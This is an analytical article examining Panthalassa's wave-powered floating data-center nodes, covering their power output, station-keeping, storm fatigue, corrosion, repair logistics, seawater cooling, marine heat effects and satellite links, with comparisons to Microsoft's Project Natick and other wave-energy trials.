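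Ocean-3 is 52 meters long, about a fifth shorter than Ocean-2. It is also slightly narrower, at 25 feet against 30, though Sheldon-Coulson gives both widths as roughly 10 meters. In long swell, the shorter tube doesn't reach water still enough for the pump. In 10-second waves, water 50 meters down still moves about 13 percent as much as water at the surface. A tube this long is better suited to 8-second waves, such as those off Oregon in summer. Ocean-3's performance will therefore be an imperfect guide to how a longer node would perform in southern swell.

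The 30 kilowatts claimed for Ocean-3 is physically plausible. In the reference sea of 3-meter, 10-second waves, which carry 44 kilowatts per meter of crest, about 335 kilowatts would cross a float 25 feet wide. Ocean-3 would need to turn about 9 percent of that into electricity. The limit set by volume for a sphere of about this size is 450 kilowatts, 15 times the claimed output.

Ocean-3 could hardly produce 30 kilowatts all year off Washington, so the figure is more likely its maximum output or what it should deliver in a fairly rough sea. In the Oregon summer sea, only about 67 kilowatts of wave power would reach the float. Ocean-3 would have to convert 45 percent of that to produce 30 kilowatts, which is more than heaving buoys generally manage. At the 9 percent share, it would produce about 6 kilowatts.

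### Ocean-4 and the step to 200 kilowatts

Ocean-4 should generate about 200 kilowatts, nearly seven times as much as Ocean-3. Its dimensions are not public. If it also captured 9 percent of the wave power crossing it, it would need a float 51 meters wide in the reference sea, far wider than any Panthalassa has proposed. In the average southern sea, where waves carry 106 kilowatts per meter, a 21-meter float would be enough, or a 15-meter float if it captured about 13 percent. To reach 200 kilowatts, Ocean-4 therefore needs a wider hull, a higher capture rate, stronger waves or some mix of these, and Ocean-3 can test only the capture rate.

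Sheldon-Coulson claims a capacity factor (average output divided by maximum output) of more than 90 percent. If that is true and Ocean-4's maximum is 200 kilowatts, it would average more than 180 kilowatts. But no prototype has run long enough to verify the claim.

The schedule leaves little time to learn from the pilots. The last two Ocean-3 units are due by summer 2027, and Ocean-4 is due the same year. Panthalassa will have to settle much of Ocean-4's design before any Ocean-3 node has gone through all four seasons. Sheldon-Coulson said "the really full scale system" would start in early 2028. He may have meant an even larger node after Ocean-4, or the commercial date may have moved.

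### Chips per node and nodes per gigawatt

TBPN Digest reports that a node of 200 kilowatts to 1 megawatt would run hundreds to roughly 1,000 "GPU equivalents", or about one per kilowatt. That is optimistic for the chips in large data centers. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws about 120 kilowatts, or 1.7 kilowatts per chip, including the rack's processors, memory and network switches. The table gives chip counts at both rates, assuming that all the power goes to computing. The 400-kilowatt row shows the size that Sheldon-Coulson expects to be most economical for most uses.

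| Node | Power | Chips at 1 kW each | Chips at 1.7 kW each | Nodes for one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-3 | 30 kW | 30 | 18 | 33,000 |
| Ocean-4 | 200 kW | 200 | 120 | 5,000 |
| Expected best size | 400 kW | 400 | 240 | 2,500 |
| Largest design | 1 MW | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |

Ocean-3 could power about a quarter of one Blackwell rack. That is enough to test whether the chips stay cool, whether the software handles changing power and whether answers reach land, but far too little to provide meaningful computing capacity. Even Ocean-4 would run fewer than two such racks. Shayle Kann, the podcast's host, observed that a node up to 30 meters wide and 70 meters deep would do the work of a single rack in a large data center. Sheldon-Coulson agreed that this was "crazy to think about", but pointed out that powering a rack with solar panels also takes a lot of land.

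The node counts assume constant full power. If Ocean-4 averaged 90 percent of 200 kilowatts, a gigawatt would take about 5,600 nodes.

### Longer trials by other companies

The Scottish company Mocean Energy, which now also plans floating data centers, tested a wave energy converter at sea for 13 months, ending in spring 2024. The test began before Ocean-2's three-week trial and ended after it. TechSpot reports that the converter generated about 10 kilowatts, a third of what Panthalassa expects from Ocean-3, and kept generating in waves as high as 40 feet. Its output dropped in smaller waves.

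Mocean disclosed that its machine did worse in weak waves, but Panthalassa has yet to publish that kind of result. Performance in weak waves is critical for a wave machine that powers computers. Mocean's trial doesn't show that it can build the 500-kilowatt nodes it now wants, which would be 50 times as powerful as the machine it tested. Panthalassa's planned step from Ocean-3 to Ocean-4 is much smaller, but Ocean-3 hasn't been to sea.

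Other developers have also released figures. According to the US Department of Energy's *CalWave Successfully Completes Open-Water Pilot Project*, CalWave kept a small anchored device off San Diego for ten months in 2021 and 2022, and it was operational 99 percent of the time without intervention. CorPower tested a buoy 9 meters in diameter off Portugal for six months, and New Atlas reported that its output to the grid peaked at about 600 kilowatts. That is 20 times the output expected from Ocean-3, whose float is only slightly narrower. But a peak may last only moments, so the comparison is weak evidence of which machine would produce more over a year.

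### What three weeks can and cannot show

Three weeks were long enough for Panthalassa to learn whether Ocean-2 turned upright, floated as intended, pumped water and generated electricity. The crew could also measure its output in different sea conditions and compare the results with their computer model. If the two agreed closely, the company would have more reason to trust its simulations of larger nodes. Its investors may have seen such a comparison. If Panthalassa published one showing output against wave height and period, outsiders could judge the 200-kilowatt claim without waiting for Ocean-4.

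The trial was too short to measure a year's output. It covered three weeks of one winter, so it missed the weak seas of summer, and the weather in those weeks may have been unusual.

It is also very little evidence of reliability, even if nothing broke, and Panthalassa has not said whether anything did. If breakdowns come at random, a machine that breaks down once a week on average would still have a 5 percent chance of running for three weeks without one. A machine that breaks down every ten weeks on average, which would be useless a thousand miles from port, would have about a three in four chance.

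Sheldon-Coulson says Panthalassa can design its turbines to last 5, 10 or 15 years. To show with 95 percent confidence that a node runs for ten years on average between breakdowns, the company would need 30 node-years at sea without a breakdown. The three Ocean-3 nodes would take a decade to accumulate that much time, while 30 nodes could do it in a year. But a one-year test of new nodes would not reveal a seal or bearing that starts to wear out in its fifth year. For now, Panthalassa's main evidence about wear comes from long endurance tests of such components in its laboratories, some of them in seawater.

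## Steering, surviving storms and getting repaired

Panthalassa tested Ocean-2 for three weeks close to port. A commercial node, with no crew or engine, would have to reach waters hundreds of miles from land, stay there for years and return. The intended region includes the belts of the Southern Ocean that sailors call the roaring forties and furious fifties, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Compute on the High Seas* (2026).

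### Getting there

An upright node is too deep for a harbor, since few shipping channels are deeper than 20 meters. A tug therefore tows it out lying flat, and the crew turns it upright in deep water. FLIP, a 108-meter research platform owned by the US Navy, went to sea the same way for about 60 years. It stood on end by flooding tanks at its stern, which took about half an hour, close to the 31 minutes Ocean-2 needed. But FLIP's designers wanted a hull that hardly moved in waves, while a node has to move a lot to make power.

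From there the node is propelled only by the shape of its hull, according to Energy Digital. A patent, *Wave-powered propulsion shroud* (2026), describes how this could work. The patent is almost certainly Panthalassa's, because its hull has the same float, tube, reservoir and turbine as the node, and one version holds a server rack. A curved plate, like half of a pipe split lengthwise, covers one side of the hull between the float and a wide collar on the tube. As the hull bobs, the pressure drops in the space between float and collar. Water rushes in, hits the inside of the plate and pushes the node forward. Uneven drag on the plate and jets of water may add to the thrust. The inventors don't commit to any one mechanism, which makes it harder to predict how a larger hull would perform.

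The thrust generally points against the waves. The Jerusalem Post describes a cutout at the bottom of Ocean-3's hull that works as an underwater sail, which may be a version of the same idea.

A node can travel about 30 miles a day, according to the notes for a podcast interview with Sheldon-Coulson on Brapodd, a podcast directory. That is 0.56 meters a second, or 1.1 knots, less than half of walking pace. The figure is believable because the Wave Glider, a much smaller drone made by Liquid Robotics, has done about the same. It has a float the size of a surfboard and a set of fins hanging several meters below. The waves lift the float, the float pulls the fins up, and the fins tilt and drive the drone forward. In 2011 and 2012, one crossed the Pacific from San Francisco to Australia, covering about 9,000 nautical miles in just over a year, an average of 28 statute miles a day.

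A node is heavier and bulkier than the Wave Glider, though. If it presents 500 square meters of hull to the water and has a drag coefficient of 0.7, pushing it at 30 miles a day takes about 30 kilowatts. A propeller system that wasted half its energy would need 60 kilowatts, nearly a third of Ocean-4's output, so taking thrust directly from the waves saves a lot of electricity. Nodes will probably stay slow, because the power required grows with the cube of the speed, and going twice as fast would take eight times as much.

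### Holding station without an anchor

Station-keeping means holding a floating object within a chosen area. Ships and platforms often use anchors for this, but a second patent on a node-like machine, *Method and systems for free-floating nautical stationkeeping* (2026), gives reasons to avoid them in deep water. The lines might have to be 5 kilometers long, and the lines and hull would need extra strength to survive storms. Moorings would also cost too much for a large fleet, and one node's lines could obstruct nearby nodes.

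Sheldon-Coulson told Latitude Media that a node's shape mostly keeps it in position, and that a navigation system corrects it if it strays. In one design in the patent, pipes on opposite sides of the float squirt water along its surface to spin the hull slowly. The Magnus effect, which makes a spinning ball curve in the air, also pushes a spinning cylinder sideways as it moves through water. A controller on land could therefore steer the node with little energy by changing the speed and direction of its spin. But the jets need valves, and other versions in the patent use flaps or propellers, so the claim that the turbine is the node's only moving part seems to leave out the steering gear.

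Spinning can redirect the push of wind and waves, but it can't resist a uniform current. The Magnus effect requires the hull to move relative to the water, and a steady current carries both along together. To resist the current, the node needs thrust from its hull.

In the Southern Ocean, wind, waves and current all push mainly east. The current near the surface is commonly 0.1 to 0.3 meters a second. At 0.25 meters a second, it would carry a node 13 miles east each day, so a node traveling west at its full speed of 30 miles a day would advance 17 miles. In the narrow jets where the current exceeds 0.56 meters a second, the node would drift east even at full speed. It would also make less progress west if 30 miles a day is a best case, or if high winds push hard on the exposed float.

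A node doesn't need to hold a tight position, because it has no cable and can reach a satellite from anywhere in the region. The patent allows an area up to 500 miles across. A node drifting 13 miles a day from the middle would take 19 days to leave that area, and it would drift only about 7 miles in half a day of calm. The inventors also suggest letting a node circle the Earth along a path such as 60 degrees south, which crosses no land. One lap at the same drift speed would take about two and a half years. But winter sea ice reaches that latitude in places, and icebergs drift north of it.

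The direct evidence that Panthalassa can do any of this is the figure-eight videos that Sheldon-Coulson mentions. The videos would show control of direction, but not the ability to stay in one area for a year against a current. Ticona Rollano, Hume and Martinez (2023) studied how platforms can hold their position without moorings, working at a US national laboratory. They note that such platforms often rely on a motor, and they left the viability and cost of possible uses, including deep-sea wind farms, to later research.

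### What waves do to the steel

In a sea with a significant wave height of 10 meters, the highest wave in three hours is typically about 19 meters. A buoy near Campbell Island, south of New Zealand, recorded a 23.8-meter wave in May 2018.

A floating hull moves with such waves, so it takes less force than a fixed platform would. But a node is so long that its two ends sit in water moving at different speeds. In a 19-meter wave with a period of 14 seconds, the water moves at about 4 meters a second at the surface and 1 meter a second at a depth of 70 meters. The wave pushes the float while the slower water resists the tube, and the steel between them bends. Flooding the hull to make it float lower would reduce the load, provided the controls still work when the storm arrives.

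Panthalassa's main structural strategy is to keep the shape simple. It builds the nodes from plate steel, and TBPN Digest reports that each surface curves in only one direction, so standard machines can roll the plates and automated heads can weld them. Offshore wind companies make monopiles, the giant steel tubes that carry turbines, the same way. A round hull is also equally strong against waves from any direction. According to Turoczy, the company says the nodes will resist the ocean because they have no structural moving parts. That design leaves no hinges or rams to fail, but it doesn't protect the welds.

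Welds matter because of fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads that are each too small to break the steel. Waves 10 seconds apart load the hull about 3.15 million times a year, or 47 million times in 15 years. A common design rule allows a good weld between two plates 2 million cycles if the stress swings by 90 megapascals each time. Life falls with the cube of the swing:

allowed swing = 90 × (2 ÷ 47)^(1/3) ≈ 31 megapascals

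That is less than a tenth of the stress at which ordinary structural steel starts to bend permanently. Real waves vary, so designers add up the damage from loads of different sizes. The calculation still shows why a hull can survive its worst storm and then crack in year eight. Doubling the stress at a weld cuts the weld's life to an eighth. Designers can keep the stress low with thicker plate, but this costs money and changes how the hull floats.

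Plates that curve in only one direction form cones and cylinders, and stress concentrates at the angles where these meet. The propulsion plate may be a worse problem, because it works partly by letting water slam into it. The patent suggests welding it to the hull, so every wave would load the welds.

Many monopiles have stood in rough seas for over a decade, which supports the manufacturing method but doesn't show that a free-floating node has the right plate thickness at each joint. The only wave height made public from Ocean-2's trial is a forecast of 6 feet. A sea with 10-meter (33-foot) waves holds about 30 times as much energy per square meter. Mocean's trial in 40-foot waves is better evidence of storm survival, but it tested a different machine.

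If each node in a fleet of 5,000 had a 1 percent chance per year of meeting a storm beyond its design strength, an average of 50 nodes would meet one each year. But neighboring nodes share the same weather, so there might be no losses in most years, and then one storm could damage hundreds.

### Rust and growth

TechRadar's *The ocean is really unlimited in terms of how much energy* lists corrosion and biofouling (the growth of organisms on surfaces in seawater) among the main risks to the nodes. TechSpot names the same two risks, along with drifting.

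Bare steel under seawater loses roughly 0.1 millimeters a year, and several times more in the splash zone, where waves keep it wet and air supplies oxygen. Over 15 years, that could mean losing 1.5 millimeters of steel underwater and 5 or more in the splash zone. Corrosion also roughens the steel, which gives fatigue cracks a place to start. Sheldon-Coulson told Latitude Media that Panthalassa is planning on coatings that last at least 15 years. This is reasonable for the outside of the hull. Offshore wind and oil companies routinely specify epoxy coatings meant to last about that long, and attach blocks of zinc or aluminum that corrode in place of the steel wherever the paint fails.

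The inside is harder to protect. At the top of the tube, fast-moving water and air alternate with every wave, creating a second splash zone that is hard to inspect. Panthalassa hasn't published results from coated steel in a working pump.

A coating that stops rust for 15 years may not stop barnacles for that long. Many antifouling paints slowly release a poison, and ship owners usually renew them after about five years. Slick silicone coatings last longer, but they rely on a ship's speed to wash the growth away, and a node moves at only 1 knot. Growth should be slower far from the coast, where fewer larvae drift past, though goose barnacles settle on floating objects even in mid-ocean. If growth increased the hull's drag by half and the thrust stayed the same, a node's speed would fall from 30 miles a day to about 24. Growth inside the tube would also slow the water that drives the turbine.

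### Going home for repairs

Latitude Media reports that Panthalassa expects its nodes to need repairs only very occasionally, and that they will be able to drive themselves home for maintenance. According to TBPN Digest, nodes are scheduled to spend three to five years at sea before returning for new chips. By then the hull would have been through about 9 to 16 million waves, so workers could also check it for cracks and renew the paint.

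The table shows how long one leg of the trip takes. The second column assumes the full 30 miles a day, and the third subtracts a current of 0.25 meters a second.

| Distance to port | Node in still water | Node against the current | Tow at 5 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 miles | 10 days | 18 days | 2 days |
| 500 miles | 17 days | 30 days | 4 days |
| 1,000 miles | 33 days | 60 days | 7 days |
| 2,000 miles | 67 days | 120 days | 14 days |

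A node travelling under its own power would take about seven months to cover the roughly 6,300 miles from the coast of Washington to 45 degrees south, so a southern fleet would need a port in the Southern Hemisphere. Even there, a returning node would have to stop in deep water, where a crew would lay it flat again and tow it to port.

On a planned trip the node can probably keep computing, because its pump works wherever there are waves. But if the turbine fails 1,000 miles out, the node loses at least 67 days, or 1,600 hours, to the journey home and back, not counting the repair. In the company's simulations, a node loses no more than 88 hours a year to weak waves, so a single failure would take away as much computing time as 18 years of weak waves.

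Repair at sea would be quicker but seldom possible in the Southern Ocean. OPB describes the floats as covered in ladders and portals, so people do expect to climb aboard. But crews who service offshore wind turbines usually stop stepping across from small boats when waves pass about 1.5 meters, and larger ships with stabilized gangways can work in waves of perhaps 3 meters. Waves in the Southern Ocean seldom drop below that, so the same steady waves that make the region attractive for power would keep mechanics off the nodes for most of the year.

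The number of visits also grows with the fleet. If each node returns every four years, one gigawatt of Ocean-4 nodes would make 1,250 visits a year, or three to four a day.

### Nodes that can't get home

A node that loses its generator still has thrust, because the waves and hull provide it, but it needs electricity for valves, navigation and radio. With the chips off, a 400-kilowatt-hour battery could supply half a kilowatt for about 33 days, just long enough to cover 1,000 miles in still water. If the steering fails, the hull keeps pushing in whatever direction it faces, and a ship has to fetch it. A ship making 12 knots would need three days to go 1,000 miles, then a week or more to tow the node back. *Self-propelled buoyant energy converter and method for deploying same* (Moffat and Sheldon-Coulson, 2022) is a patent that covers a system for positioning and moving whole farms of such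 machines, but the company hasn't said who would collect a disabled node.

Md Jahidul Islam, a University of Florida researcher who studied underwater data centers, warned that isolated sites are harder to monitor and that operators may struggle to identify a broken component. In a statement to Fortune (2026), Panthalassa called such concerns "a non-issue" for its design, citing solid-state electronics, isolation inside a pressure vessel and environmental testing. Those measures protect the computers against shock and sound, but they don't help anyone on land find a crack in a weld.

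Collisions are unlikely if nodes stay away from busy shipping routes, as recommended in the station-keeping patent. But a large fleet would raise the risk for any ship that crossed its area. If 5,000 nodes shared a circle 500 miles across, they would float about 6 miles apart. A ship 30 meters wide that crossed the middle of the circle without keeping a lookout would have roughly a one in three chance of hitting a node 20 meters wide. Lights, radar reflectors and radio transponders should prevent nearly all such accidents, whether or not the law requires them on uncrewed vessels. A node would be most dangerous if it lost power and partly flooded, because it would float low in high seas and transmit nothing. A separate tracking beacon with its own battery would be a cheap precaution. If that failed too, searchers would have to start from the node's last known position, and the search area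 would grow every day.

### Barnard's objection and Robertson's ships

Robertson put the chance of building a node strong enough to survive at 100 percent. "We built millions of ships that survive the worst ocean conditions," he told Latitude Media. Barnard's criticism in CleanTechnica addresses the same question, but Robertson wasn't responding to it.

Shipping losses support Robertson's view of the hull. In recent years insurers have counted around 30 large ships lost annually out of roughly 100,000. At that rate, a fleet of 5,000 nodes would lose one or two a year, which a business could absorb. But ships survive partly because people steer and maintain them. Officers avoid the worst storms and turn the bow into the waves, crews pump out leaks and paint over rust, and owners put the ships in dry dock about twice every five years. A node is too slow to avoid a storm and has no crew on board.

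Barnard argues that all the parts of his "stack" have to work in the same machine at the same time, including wave energy conversion, floating structures, autonomous station-keeping and corrosion control. He doesn't show that any of these four is impossible, and the offshore industries already manage at least two of them well. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of working well enough, the chance that all four did would be 66 percent. Panthalassa can improve those odds by fixing what fails and trying again, as Robertson hopes it will.

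The other half of Barnard's criticism, about operations, is harder to answer. Robertson's ships show that steel can last at sea when people look after it, but people will see Panthalassa's steel only once every three to five years. Ocean-3 can begin to test whether it lasts at fairly low risk, since a tug can reach the North Pacific off Washington if the node can't return on its own.

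## Cooling chips with seawater

An Ocean-4 node that supplies 200 kilowatts to its chips must also remove about 200 kilowatts of heat, roughly the output of 130 household space heaters. The sea can easily absorb that heat, but it is harder to get it out of a sealed compartment that no technician will open for three to five years.

### From the chip to the sea

A modern AI chip turns about a kilowatt of electricity into heat in an area smaller than a playing card. Air can't easily carry away that much heat, so operators attach a cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels inside, and pump liquid through it. For the same volume and temperature rise, water absorbs more than 3,000 times as much heat as air.

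The warm liquid then has to pass its heat to the sea without letting salt water near the electronics. Picano and Niyato's *Surveying the Evolution from Offshore Data Centers to Autonomous Oceanic Computing* compares two main ways of doing this. In a plate heat exchanger, coolant and seawater flow on opposite sides of thin metal sheets. Crews can replace these plates, which are often made of titanium because seawater corrodes many other metals. The coolant can instead release its heat through the hull, which avoids the need for a seawater pump, but the heat then has to cross thick, painted steel.

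Panthalassa's founders considered several ways to cool chips with seawater. *Self-powered computing buoy* (Sheldon-Coulson and Moffat, 2020) describes mounting computers on the hull wall, immersing them in a liquid that touches the wall, and placing heat exchangers in the moving water of a wave machine. In another version, a liquid boils on the chips and its vapor condenses on a surface cooled by the sea. GeoGarage (2026) describes the current design only as a sealed, seawater-cooled container, which could mean any of these.

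The amount of seawater needed follows from a short formula:

heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Warming a kilogram of seawater by 1 °C takes about 3.99 kilojoules. To remove 200 kilowatts of heat while warming the water by 5 °C, a node needs 200 ÷ (3.99 × 5), or about 10 kilograms of seawater a second. That flow would fill a bathtub in about 15 seconds. A one-megawatt node would need about 50 kilograms a second for the same temperature rise.

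Running a node's turbine at 200 kilowatts already takes 5 cubic meters of water a second, some 500 times the cooling flow. If all the chips' heat went into that stream, the water would warm by only 0.01 °C. In Sheldon-Coulson's nearly closed loop, the water would slowly heat up, but a tube 4 meters across and 60 meters long has about 750 square meters of steel touching the sea, enough to keep the water inside within about a degree of the water outside.

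Cooling through the hull also looks feasible. Suppose each square meter of painted steel passes 150 watts per degree of temperature difference, and the coolant is 20 °C warmer than the sea. Shedding 200 kilowatts would then take 67 square meters, a band 1.4 meters high around a hull 15 meters across. Growth on the steel would slow the cooling, and Picano and Niyato cite a finding that a bacterial film 1 millimeter thick can halve heat transfer. To compensate, Panthalassa would need twice the area or a coolant 40 °C warmer than the sea. It would have to build in that reserve from the start, because nobody will clean the surface until the node returns to shore.

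### How much power and water the sea saves

Engineers measure a data center's overhead by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power it draws divided by the power its computers use. The ideal PUE is 1.0. At a PUE of 1.2, every 100 kilowatts of computing requires another 20 for cooling, electrical losses and lighting.

The energy saved by cooling with seawater depends heavily on the land-based center used for comparison. The University of Georgia's *China Opens World’s First Wind-Powered Underwater Data Center* says air conditioning uses 40 to 50 percent of a conventional center's electricity, which implies a PUE of at least 1.7 to 2. A PUE that high indicates an old or inefficient building. The Uptime Institute's surveys find an average PUE of about 1.5, and Google reported 1.09 across its data centers for 2024.

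A node would still need pumps. If the seawater pump works against one atmosphere of pressure and is 50% efficient, it would draw about 2 kilowatts. A similar pump for the coolant would bring the total to 4 kilowatts and the PUE to about 1.02. The table shows how much computing power 200 kilowatts would support at different levels of overhead.

| Data center | PUE | Left for computing, out of 200 kW |
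|---|---|---|
| Node, counting pumps only | 1.02 | 196 kW |
| Google's average | 1.09 | 183 kW |
| Shanghai undersea center, as claimed | 1.15 | 174 kW |
| Land-based center in the founders' patent | 1.2 | 167 kW |
| Industry average | about 1.5 | 133 kW |

For the same computing, a node would use about 6 percent less electricity than Google's data centers and about a third less than the average center. The estimate for the node leaves out losses in its batteries and power electronics, which the figures for land include. Sheldon-Coulson and Moffat also leave out losses from storing power when they claim a PUE approaching 1.0.

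Data Center Frontier's *Innovations in Offshore Data Centers* relays a developer's claim that the undersea center in Shanghai uses 22.8 percent less electricity, at a PUE of about 1.15. Both figures can be right only if the comparison is with a center whose PUE is about 1.49, which is near the industry average but much worse than the best centers.

The savings in fresh water are clearer, though land-based centers also vary in how much they use. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a center cooled entirely this way would evaporate about 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a one-gigawatt campus would lose 36 million liters a day. An older estimate relayed by CREtech, 360,000 gallons a day for a 15-megawatt center, works out to 3.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, more than twice what evaporation alone requires. Many new AI centers recirculate water through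 closed loops and dry radiators, which use hardly any water but more electricity. A node would use no fresh water for cooling and would avoid most of the extra electricity.

### "Free supercooling" and longer chip life

In its May announcement, Panthalassa said the ocean provides "free supercooling" and lengthens chip lifetimes. The company presumably means very effective cooling, not supercooling in the physics sense of chilling a liquid below its freezing point without its turning solid. The seawater is free, but the heat exchangers, pumps and spare cooling area cost money.

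Construction Digital's *US Start-up Raises US$140m for Wave-Powered Data Centres* says the system uses the temperature difference between surface water and deeper water, which stays at 4 to 8 °C, but gives no source. The difference is probably small where Panthalassa wants to go, because wind often mixes the upper Southern Ocean to the full depth of a node. It also hardly matters, because the surface water is already cold enough. At 45 degrees south it is around 10 °C, which is 35 °C cooler than the 45 °C coolant Nvidia's newest racks are designed to accept. Even if the water were unusually warm, by 4 °C, that gap would shrink by only about a ninth. But the same tolerance for warm coolant lets many data centers on land do without refrigeration, so cold seawater is less of an advantage than it used to be.

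The claim about chip life has some basis, since heat speeds up several kinds of wear. Under the Arrhenius equation, which relates the speed of chemical reactions to temperature, a chip wears about half as fast at 70 °C as at 80 °C, assuming typical sensitivity to heat. To get this benefit, Panthalassa would have to run its chips cooler than its competitors do, rather than use the cold water to run them harder or save money on a smaller heat exchanger. A land operator with good liquid cooling could also choose the lower temperature. Panthalassa has published no chip lifetimes or failure rates.

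### Microsoft's sealed servers off Orkney

The most relevant experiment on server life under the sea is Microsoft's Project Natick. According to Cutler and Fowers in *Dunking the data center*, the idea came from Sean James, an employee who had served on a US Navy submarine. Microsoft tested a small capsule in the Pacific for 105 days in 2015, then built a full-scale vessel called Northern Isles.

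In spring 2018, crews lowered Microsoft's underwater data center 117 feet (36 meters) to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands, Microsoft wrote in 2020. The steel cylinder held 864 servers in dry nitrogen, with cooling equipment like that on submarines. A cable connected it to shore. Data Center Knowledge gives its size as 12.2 by 2.8 meters and its load as 240 kilowatts, slightly more than an Ocean-4 node should generate. Nobody opened it for two years. When crews raised it in July 2020, it had a thin coat of algae and barnacles.

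Microsoft reported that the underwater servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land. DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* (2024) reports that 6 of 855 servers failed under water (0.7 percent), against 8 of 135 on land (5.9 percent). DCD's underwater total is nine servers lower than Microsoft's, but that barely changes the result. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 trials. But with only 14 failures in all, the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.6-fold to 30-fold.

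Microsoft's team suspected that the main causes were the nitrogen, which corrodes metal less than oxygen does, and the absence of people who might bump into components while replacing others. The company also pointed to steady temperatures. According to Fortune, it was still studying the reasons in 2026. Of these factors, only the steady temperatures come from the sea. An operator on land could fill a room with nitrogen and keep everyone out, and Microsoft hoped to apply the findings on land. Natick is therefore much stronger evidence for sealing servers than for Panthalassa's claim that cold seawater makes chips last longer.

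Microsoft did not follow up with commercial vessels. In 2024 Noelle Walsh, who ran its cloud operations, told DCD, "My team worked on it, and it worked," but said she was not building undersea data centers anywhere. Picano and Niyato attribute the closure to commercial reasons. Data Center Frontier points out that large cloud companies constantly replace hardware, which is awkward in a sealed vessel on the seabed. ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* also stresses that such hardware is difficult to service.

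### GPUs in a hull that never stops moving

Northern Isles ran 12 racks at an average of 20 kilowatts each, about a sixth of what a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips draws. IoT For All notes that Natick's cooling system suited standard servers, and that higher-power servers might need special liquids or high-pressure helium. Liquid cooling adds hoses, seals and pumps that can leak or wear out, and a nitrogen atmosphere does little to protect them.

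Northern Isles also sat still on the seabed, while a node heaves with every wave. A hull that follows 3-meter, 10-second waves accelerates at no more than about 6 percent of gravity, and a 19-meter storm wave with a 14-second period would raise that to about 20 percent, still less than a car braking hard. Repeated motion is a bigger concern, because hoses and connectors that flex slightly with each wave can fail from fatigue, as can the hull's welds. Storm waves also slam into the hull, and in one version of the patent the computers are rigidly mounted to it, so the shocks would reach them.

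In March 2026, the shipping company NYK and its partners put a containerized data center on a floating platform at a pier in Yokohama, Japan. Data Center Frontier reports that the group will study salt damage and whether the equipment runs reliably despite vibration. The test may provide some evidence of how data centers would hold up at sea, but the water in a harbor is much calmer than the Southern Ocean.

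Changing power levels could harm the chips more than motion does. When a chip switches on, its layers heat up and expand by different amounts, which strains the solder joints. Natick had steady power from the shore, but switching chips on and off second by second to follow the waves, as the founders' patent suggests, could put the joints through millions of heating cycles a year. Panthalassa's planned batteries would prevent most of these cycles, at least until a long calm.

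Meta reported in 2024 that faults in GPUs or their memory interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model 220 times in 54 days. The training used 16,384 GPUs, so that rate is equivalent to faults in about 9 percent of them a year. If every such fault were permanent, an Ocean-4 node with 120 GPUs would lose about 38 of them in four years. At one-eighth the rate, it would lose about five. The estimate of 38 is probably too high, because restarting a GPU clears many faults. But one failed GPU can also idle working ones when they are running a single model together, so a node needs spares and software that can route around failures.

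### Where the heat goes

The clearest evidence that warm discharges can harm marine life comes from coastal power plants. Picano and Niyato cite reports that continuous discharges from these plants warm nearby water by 4 to 7 °C. The effects include less dissolved oxygen, slower phytoplankton growth and changes in seabed communities. These plants release gigawatts of heat, thousands of times as much as one node.

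Measurements near undersea computers are scarce. Hailanyun, the company behind the undersea data center off Hainan in southern China, says its equipment warmed the surrounding water by less than 1 °C. Scientific American traces that figure to a test pod in the Pearl River in 2020, not to the Hainan site. New Kerala (2026) reports that Hailanyun also claims a rise of at most 2 °C at the outlet. Both figures could be true, since water cools as it mixes. Picano and Niyato found no published field measurements of how any working offshore computing site affects marine life.

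IoT For All quotes Microsoft as saying that water a few meters downstream of the Natick vessel would warm by "a few thousandths of a degree" at most. If a current of 1 meter a second crosses the 34 square meters of the vessel's side, 240 kilowatts of heat warms that water by about 0.002 °C, which is consistent with Microsoft's figure.

Dilution depends on how much new water arrives. A fixed coastal center releases its heat in the same place for years, and a sheltered site may have little flow. In a bay of 1 square kilometer, 10 meters deep, a 24-megawatt center would warm the water by about 0.05 °C a day if none of the heat escaped. Tides and contact with the air would limit the buildup, but a poorly flushed bay could still become noticeably warmer. MERICS's *China commercializing energy efficient underwater data centers* warns that there is too little research on the effects during marine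 heatwaves, when animals may already be near the limit of the heat they can tolerate.

In the open ocean, a 200-kilowatt node would warm the water flowing past it by about 0.0005 °C on average, assuming a current of 0.1 meters a second across an area 20 meters wide and 50 meters deep. A fleet of 5,000 nodes spread over a circle 500 miles across would release about 0.002 watts per square meter, while sunlight delivers more than 100. Unlike a coastal data center running on grid power, which brings in energy from elsewhere, the nodes would add almost no heat to the ocean as a whole, because the waves they absorb would eventually have turned into heat anyway.

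Any harm would therefore be very local. Water that leaves an exchanger 5 °C warmer has to mix with about 50 times its volume before the difference falls to 0.1 °C. Until then, it could affect organisms attached to the hull and plankton in the sunlit upper layer, where much of the ocean's food chain begins. Picano and Niyato note that a moving node spreads this exposure over a larger area, and that nobody has studied whether this does less harm than heating one place continuously.

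## The satellite link and the AI work it allows

A node sends the results of its computing to land instead of electricity, which Benjamin Lee, a computer architect at the University of Pennsylvania, describes as turning an energy transmission problem into a data transmission problem. He names two limits on the satellite link, bandwidth (the amount of data it can carry each second) and delay. Neither is severe for text, because 200 kilowatts of computing produces little data. But the bandwidth is too low for the usual methods of training a large model across several nodes.

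### One request, from a user to a node and back

Panthalassa says its nodes will use satellites in low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometers up. Shayle Kann, the host of Latitude Media's podcast, said the service is Starlink, which SpaceX runs. SpaceX has more than 10,000 satellites in orbit, according to Panbo's *Starlink 2026* (2026).

Suppose a programmer in California asks an AI service to find a bug. The request travels by fiber to the service's computers on land, which pick a node that holds the right model and has free chips. A ground station, a group of dishes wired to the internet, beams the request up to a satellite. Lasers pass it from one satellite to the next until it reaches one in view of the node, and that satellite sends it down to a flat antenna on the float. The chips run the model, and the answer goes back the same way.

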